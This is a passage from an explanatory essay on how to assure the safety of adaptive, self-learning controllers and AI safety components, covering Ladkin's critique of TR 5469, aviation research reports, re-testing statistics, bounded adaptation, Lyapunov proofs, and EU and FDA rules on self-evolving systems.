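Ladkin documents the other aircraft better, with diagrams of its control system adapted from two technical papers published in 2010. The NF-15B was a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. Its adaptive system was meant to let the pilot fly normally after the loss of some control surfaces, for instance through battle damage, and to improve certain manoeuvres beyond what the standard controls allowed. He describes a neural network in such systems that receives the same sensor data as a conventional controller and modifies the commands that go to the actuators.

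Both aircraft had pilots on board and flew over a sparsely populated part of the Mojave Desert. Ladkin still considers verifying them a serious task, since an aircraft that gets into trouble can come down tens of kilometres away. According to one of the 2010 papers, which he quotes, engineers tried to cover every state of the aircraft with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running many simulated flights with randomly varied conditions.

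The argument starts from a passage that describes AI as a combination of a model and an algorithm. The model contains the knowledge, and the algorithm uses it to infer something, "e.g. to make a prediction". Ladkin compares the model to an oracle and the algorithm to a conventional program that queries it. Some theorem provers work this way, with a general logic program that calls specialised procedures for arithmetic.

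An adaptive controller works in a loop. Sensors supply data to a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The controller uses this model to choose its commands and may also revise its own settings. The commands move the aircraft, and the sensors measure the result. Ladkin finds three differences from the picture in TR 5469:

- The controller doesn't put questions to the model, because engineers fixed in advance what information it receives.
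- It has no inputs apart from those that come from the model.
- Its output is a command to the actuators, not a prediction.

He is willing to treat the first two as special cases of the oracle picture, but he calls the difference in output irreconcilable.

An adaptive controller also has a different role from the algorithm in the passage Ladkin quotes. That algorithm contains little information about the system's purpose, resembles a software library and "does not play a functional safety role". The adaptive controller contains the neural network, embodies the system's goals, and can cause an accident with a single wrong command. Engineers can hardly check it like ordinary software under IEC 61508, since the difficulty of doing so is why TR 5469 exists. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's considerations don't apply to adaptive control as they stand, and that the safety of adaptive controllers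 is still inadequately addressed after its publication.

### How much of the argument survives?

Ladkin cites the published report, but his quotations match a June 2022 draft that he reprints in an appendix. Before publication, the committee rewrote clause 8.1.2 to describe a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, and removed the sentence saying that the algorithm has no functional safety role. A network that computes commands for an aircraft fits the new wording.

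Ladkin's argument is too broad even as a criticism of the draft. The draft stated that AI is "often" built from a model and an algorithm, and it gave prediction only as an example of an output. Ladkin acknowledges that he examined no other output, because he thinks one irreconcilable difference is enough. One difference would refute the claim that all AI systems make predictions, but neither version of the text makes that claim. Clause 10.2.3 also explicitly covers AI used as a controller, with a separate safety function that keeps its output within limits.

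His point about the loop is stronger. TR 5469's three stages run in one direction, from data through learning to output, but in adaptive control the output also determines the next data. According to a note on the diagram of the stages, it leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are "tightly bound into decision loops". This omission matters little for a controller that finished its training before the flight, because engineers can test the frozen network in a simulated loop. If the controller keeps learning, each command changes the aircraft's motion, and that motion supplies new training data that change the next command, so an error can produce data that reinforce it.

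Ladkin is right that TR 5469 doesn't adequately cover adaptive controllers, at least those that learn in use. The main reason is the note that restricts levels A1 to C to offline learning, and his paper doesn't discuss that note.

The NF-15B also shows the drawback of the restriction. When a fighter loses part of its controls in flight, it no longer handles like the aircraft that engineers tested, and there is no time to retrain a network on the ground. An adaptive controller might make things worse, but a frozen one would still be using a model of the aircraft as it was before the failure.

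## What could make a self-adapting system assessable?

An assessor can examine a changing system only if something about it stays fixed. Engineers can fix the version in service, the range within which its settings may change, the test each new version must pass, or the rule by which the system learns. Each option allows more adaptation than the one before it and rests on assumptions that are harder to justify.

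| What stays fixed | What engineers can show | What they have to assume | Plausible class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the released version | this version meets its criteria | conditions stay close to those of the test until the next release | the class of any frozen model, so Class II for the arm's detector |
| the range of settings | every setting in the range is safe | the range fits the conditions in service | Class I for a few physical quantities, Class II for a detection threshold |
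| the acceptance test | each version passed before it took effect | the test suits versions and conditions that nobody has seen yet | Class II at best |
| the learning rule | the learning settles down and the equipment stays stable | the mathematical model of the equipment is accurate | Class II for some controllers, Class III for detecting people |

The last three rows need a permissive reading of TR 5469's table, because its note allows only offline learning at levels A1 to C.

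### Learning in the field, releasing frozen versions

When the manufacturer retrains the network offline on images from its customers' arms, each arm keeps a frozen version until the next release. For simple inputs, engineers can check such a version by analysis as well as tests. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also known as TC-16-4, gives the example of a network that calculates an aircraft's fuel level from sensor readings. The frozen network agreed well with the test data but could still have produced a false reading between two tested points, so engineers proved mathematically that its output stays within bounds there. Wilkinson and colleagues also want evidence that the updating mechanism is off, so that the network can't accidentally start learning in flight.

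A neural network that processes camera images has far more inputs than a fuel gauge, and engineers can't place test points close together across 10,000 pixels. They have to rely more on tests, and with each release they have to ask whether the old test results still apply.

### What re-testing costs

A detector passes the zero-failure test for a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 approaches if it handles 2,995 approaches without a miss. If every update voids that result, the team has to repeat the whole test for each release.

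| Releases | Staged approaches per year | Hours at one approach a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yearly | 2,995 | 50 |
| quarterly | 11,980 | 200 |
| monthly | 35,940 | 599 |
| nightly | 1,093,175 | 18,220 |

Testing nightly releases would keep more than two test sites busy around the clock. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also says that, for aircraft, the need to assure every new version limits how often a developer can update.

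Repeating the test also weakens it. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if a team tests 14 such versions, at least one is more likely than not to pass. To keep that chance below 5% over a year of monthly releases, each version has to handle 5,478 approaches instead of 2,995. The testing then takes almost 1,100 hours a year.

### Which evidence can carry over?

After an update, evidence about the unchanged parts is the easiest to reuse. If only the network's weights change, the team doesn't have to re-examine the processor or the brakes, as long as an analysis confirms that the change doesn't affect them.

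The team can also record the 2,995 approaches once and replay them to each new version. This works for a detector because a person walks into view in the same way whatever the network reports, at least until the arm stops. It doesn't work for a controller, because different commands would have led to different sensor readings. The recordings also lose their value if engineers use the failures to adjust the network until it passes, because that in effect trains it on the test.

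A third argument compares the two versions. The new version can miss a person only if the old one missed that person too, or if the update lost a detection:

miss rate of the new version ≤ miss rate of the old version + rate of lost detections

Suppose the old version passed a slightly longer test of 3,328 approaches, which shows that it misses fewer than 9 people in 10,000. The team then runs the new version silently on 100 arms while the old one stays in control. If the new version loses none of the old one's detections in 29,956 approaches, it loses fewer than 1 in 10,000. Together, these results put the new version's miss rate below the original limit of 10 in 10,000. If each arm sees 30 approaches a day, the silent run takes ten days, and nobody has to stage any approaches. Each result has 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90%.

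Someone still has to check every image in which only the old version reported a person, because in many of them the old version will have mistaken a pallet for a person. At seven false alarms per arm per day, there could be 7,000 such images.

The comparison works for updates that add detections and lose none. It fails if the factory has changed since the old version passed its test. For example, once workers put on winter coats, the old miss rate no longer applies, and the team needs a new test with people in coats. This limitation is serious because such changes are the main reason for updating. The FAA wants future assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions, but its roadmap doesn't set out any.

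### Adapting within fixed limits

A system can also adjust a few values by itself while it works. For values that affect only efficiency, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest setting a safe range and using a monitor to check that the learned value stays inside it. If the value leaves the range, the system returns to a fixed value, such as the midpoint. Engineers must also show that this sudden jump does no harm.

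They warn that an error matters more when a controller depends on the value, because the error can then reduce stability even if the value stays within the range. For example, suppose the warehouse robot estimates its braking strength from recent stops, and engineers allow estimates between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s². At 2 metres per second and with a delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs 1.85 metres to stop at the weakest permitted braking and 1.43 metres at the strongest.

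If the robot estimates 2.4 but its worn brakes deliver only 1.6, both within the range, it reacts 1.43 metres from a person and hits them at about 1.15 metres per second. With the midpoint of 2.0 as its fallback, it would still hit them at about 0.9 metres per second, so a safety function should fall back on the worst value in the range.

Engineers can also let the software adapt in only one direction. If they have approved the robot for a braking strength of 2.0, the software may use a lower value but never a higher one. A wrong estimate can then make the robot needlessly cautious, but it can't make the robot start braking later than it would with a fixed setting of 2.0. This kind of adaptation is the strongest candidate for Class I because the formula is based on mechanics and the range is easy to check.

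The range itself can become wrong. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, discusses a neural controller for jet engines that learns within limits derived from a hazard analysis. One hazard is surge, an instability of the airflow that can destroy the engine. In the paper's example, the engine normally keeps a surge margin of 6.6%, but a margin of 1% is acceptable if the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. A controller with fixed limits could prevent the engine from producing that thrust.

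Kurd and colleagues propose a system that assesses risks and sets new limits during flight. This could help in an emergency, but the assessor would have to examine how the system chooses its limits, which is much harder than checking a fixed range. They also report that engineers find it impractical to work out such limits for controllers with several inputs.

### Jaguar Land Rover's adaptive monitor

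Carmakers have at least one possible example of adaptation under an existing standard. *Development of an Adaptive Safety Monitoring Function* (McGeoch, Botes and colleagues, 2015) describes a monitor that Jaguar Land Rover invented while developing a propulsion system according to the principles of ISO 26262. Like conventional monitoring software, it detects faults in the software that controls the propulsion, but it also adapts to that software over time. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a fixed monitor checks a component that learns.

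The monitor could adapt to a fault and accept it as normal. The safety argument relies on the driver's mental model of how strongly the car accelerates for a given push on the pedal. Drivers adjust this model when the car changes gradually, so the monitor is allowed to adapt only in a way that matches the driver's adjustment.

In an invented example, a half-pressed pedal normally produces 1.5 m/s², the monitor allows a difference of 0.5 m/s² from its expected value, and that expected value can shift by at most 0.01 m/s² per hour of driving. If a fault suddenly raises the acceleration to 2.5 m/s², the monitor reacts. If the acceleration rises by 0.009 m/s² per hour, it reaches 2.5 m/s² after about 111 hours without an alarm. The regular driver has probably got used to it by then, but someone who borrows the car has not. An outer limit on the expected value would protect that person as well.

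McGeoch and colleagues describe practical problems they solved during development and discuss the outlook for commercial applications. Their work suggests that engineers can develop an adaptive safety function under ISO 26262, but it doesn't provide a record of safe use on the road.

### Testing each update before it takes effect

The arm could also train a new version by itself and install it only if it passes an automatic test, though the test is the difficult part. It would keep the last accepted version in case the new one causes trouble.

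An automatic test needs correct answers to compare the results with. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that these can be hard to establish for an adaptive system, because nobody knows exactly what state it has reached through learning. For a person detector, the manufacturer can store labelled recordings on the arm, but these show only the scenes engineers thought of before delivery. If the arm learns to detect people in a new kind of protective suit, the recordings can't show whether it does so reliably.

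Frequent testing also makes it more likely that some bad version will pass by chance. If the arm produced a version exactly at the limit every night and tested each one on fresh approaches, about 18 would pass in a year.

Going back to the last accepted version isn't always safe either. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) revise their earlier rule for Type II adaptations to let a system return to a previous configuration if it meets that configuration's operating conditions. The arm therefore shouldn't return in November to a version that engineers accepted only for summer clothing. If no stored version suits the present conditions, the arm has to stop or rely on its laser scanner.

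The updating software can cause accidents too. Diemert and Weber complain that existing analyses look for hazards in the system that does the work and neglect the part that adapts it. Their method examines each action of the adapting part and asks whether it could be dangerous to take the action, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or stop too soon. Installing an update on the arm could be dangerous in several of these ways:

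- The software installs a version that misses people.
- It fails to install a version that corrects a known fault.
- It installs a good version while someone is walking towards the arm, and the detector is off for a few seconds.

Engineers can prevent the last of these by allowing updates only when the drives have no power. They could argue for Class II if the stored test covers everything that the updates can change. If the updates can change any of a network's weights, such a test may not exist, and the system would then be in Class III.

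### Proving something about the learning rule

For some controllers, engineers can prove that the learning works without testing each version. Take a machine whose deviation x from its target grows by itself at an unknown constant rate a, roughly like a pendulum that begins to topple. The controller pushes back with a strength k, and it raises k as long as there is a deviation:

dx/dt = (a − k)·x

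dk/dt = γ·x²

Here γ is the speed of learning. The proof uses a method named after the mathematician Lyapunov. Engineers define a quantity V that combines the deviation with the distance between k and a sufficient strength, a + 1:

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (a − k)·x² + (k − a − 1)·x² = −x²

So V falls whenever there is a deviation. Since V can't drop below zero, the deviation must eventually decay to zero. This holds for every value of a, and engineers don't have to test any values of k.

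The deviation can still become large first. If it starts at 0.1 and k starts at zero, its peak is

√(0.1² + a²/γ)

With a = 2 and γ = 1, the peak is about 2.0, or twenty times the starting value. If the pendulum hits something at 1.0, the machine breaks even though the controller is stable in theory. Faster learning, with γ = 100, reduces the peak to 0.22.

But faster learning makes the controller more sensitive to noise. Because x² is never negative, every measurement error raises k and nothing lowers it. Suppose the errors are typically 0.1 and the controller acts 100 times a second. At that rate, it becomes unstable once k exceeds about 200. Noise alone can push k past 200 in less than six hours with γ = 1, and in less than four minutes with γ = 100. The proof remains correct, but it assumes perfect measurements and a controller that acts continuously.

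Wilkinson and colleagues list remedies for such problems. One is a dead band, which stops the learning when the deviation is too small to be informative, but leaves small errors uncorrected. They also recommend L1 adaptive control, a design method that separates the speed of learning from robustness, so that fast adaptation doesn't make the system less stable. And they want monitors that check the proof's assumptions during operation and trigger a recovery if one fails.

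A controller with such a proof and such monitors could plausibly qualify as Class II. The approach doesn't work for the arm's person detector, because no equation links its weights to the people it will miss. Engineers might be able to prove that the weights settle, but a detector with the settled weights could still miss people in winter coats.

### What aviation researchers concluded

TC-16-4, by Wilkinson and colleagues, combines several of these routes. It examines a flight controller that applies its learned settings only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. It concludes that testing alone probably can't support certification, because the learned values can combine in infinitely many ways. Engineers should first define the safety properties of the whole system, including when adaptation may start, the allowed range of each learned value, and what happens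 if a value leaves that range. They should then prove mathematically that the design has these properties.

The researchers thought this would fit into the existing rules for aircraft without major changes. But engineers lacked two of the techniques it needs, a way to sort the possible learned states into a manageable number of groups and a way to measure how many of these states their tests had covered. The researchers also recommended a trial on a real adaptive system, up to and including flight tests. At the time, no commercial aircraft used adaptive controllers of this type.

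Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* earlier proposed limiting when an aircraft may adapt. The aircraft would normally fly on conventional controls and switch to an adaptive mode only when these can no longer control it, for instance after damage. A regulator might accept a less predictable controller in an aircraft that would otherwise probably crash, but would worry a great deal about the aircraft switching modes at the wrong moment.

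Rushby cites an Airbus A300 flown by American Airlines in May 1997. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a protective mechanism treated the correct roll-rate reading as implausible and reset part of the electronics. As a result, the pilots lost their instruments while they were trying to recover control.

Rushby would avoid such mistakes by deriving the switch from the safety case, which lists the assumptions under which the conventional controls are safe. A monitor checks these assumptions in flight and permits the adaptive mode only when one of them fails. This works only if the list is complete, so Rushby uses automated logic tools to search for missing assumptions.

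He demonstrates this on two computers that check each other's outputs. The tool produced counterexamples until he added three assumptions, including that two faulty computers never produce the same output. The example has no adaptive component, which he left for future work.

He also argues that a simple monitor may contain no faults at all. A "probability of perfection" of 0.999 means that, of 1,000 monitors developed in a similar way, only one would be expected ever to fail. In a suitable architecture, engineers can multiply the doubt about the monitor by the failure probability of another channel. If that channel fails in 1 of 1,000 demands, the result is

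0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

Multiplying the two channels' probabilities is normally risky because one cause can defeat both channels. Glare, for example, can defeat both a camera network and its monitor. A perfect monitor doesn't have this problem, since it never fails. But no test can measure a probability of perfection, so the 0.999 is a judgement about how carefully people developed the monitor. The product also doesn't cover a needless switch to the adaptive mode, because no second channel prevents it. Rushby accepts that the monitor's perfection is then a dominant factor.

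Regulators have not yet adopted either proposal as a general method. The FAA's August 2024 roadmap still treats AI that learns in service as a research topic. According to the roadmap, developers can't qualify every version of such a system, so they have to assure the learning itself. New rules might require active monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA wants to gain experience with AI in lower-risk applications first, such as experimental aircraft and small drones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in its notice 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as the first step of the rulemaking task.

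### Self-evolving behaviour in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body is an independent organisation authorised to carry out such checks. The manufacturer can't simply declare that these components comply with the law.

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, take the wording to cover only systems that continue to develop or learn after they are placed on the market or put into operation. This excludes frozen models. A broader reading could include every trained network, since training also makes behaviour evolve, but the narrower one fits the word "self" better because engineers decide when to retrain a frozen model.

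A frozen person detector may still need assessment by a notified body, because the regulation separately lists protective devices that detect people. According to Wolny and colleagues, these devices might need a third-party assessment if no harmonised standard covers them. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to conform with the law.

An arm that retrains its network every night and installs the result by itself would probably count as self-evolving, even if it tests each version first. The detector with the capped threshold is harder to classify. Its behaviour changes in service, but a rule that adds 0.01 to the threshold after each false alarm may not count as machine learning.

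The regulation and TR 5469 both treat learning in service as a special case. Under the regulation, a manufacturer can sell a person detector that keeps learning if a notified body accepts the evidence, but TR 5469 doesn't include a method for judging that evidence.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, amended the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act. Previously, an AI safety component that needed a third-party assessment under the Machinery Regulation was also a high-risk system under the AI Act. The amendment moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I to regulate it through its own sectoral law, a reason quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, the AI-related safety requirements now come from that sectoral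 law, and self-evolving safety components still need a third-party assessment.

Manufacturers may have to work for a while without AI standards written for machinery. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote in May, before the amendment was adopted, that manufacturers could rely on standards developed for the AI Act in the meantime.

Wolny and colleagues say the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but they wrote before the amendment. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions a delay for the AI Act's high-risk obligations but none for the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers should still prepare for 20 January 2027.

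### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law has a closer match for systems that adapt within limits. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled device software covers both changes the manufacturer makes by hand and changes the software makes automatically.

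The EU rule on self-evolving components determines who has to assess them, whereas a change control plan settles which later changes the regulator has already accepted. A plan for the arm's detector could allow thresholds up to 6.8, include the test of the highest setting, and require a new test if people's average score falls. A manufacturer could also write a plan for monthly retraining, with fixed criteria for each release. A network that freely changes its own weights would be much harder to cover, because the manufacturer would have to describe changes that nobody can predict.
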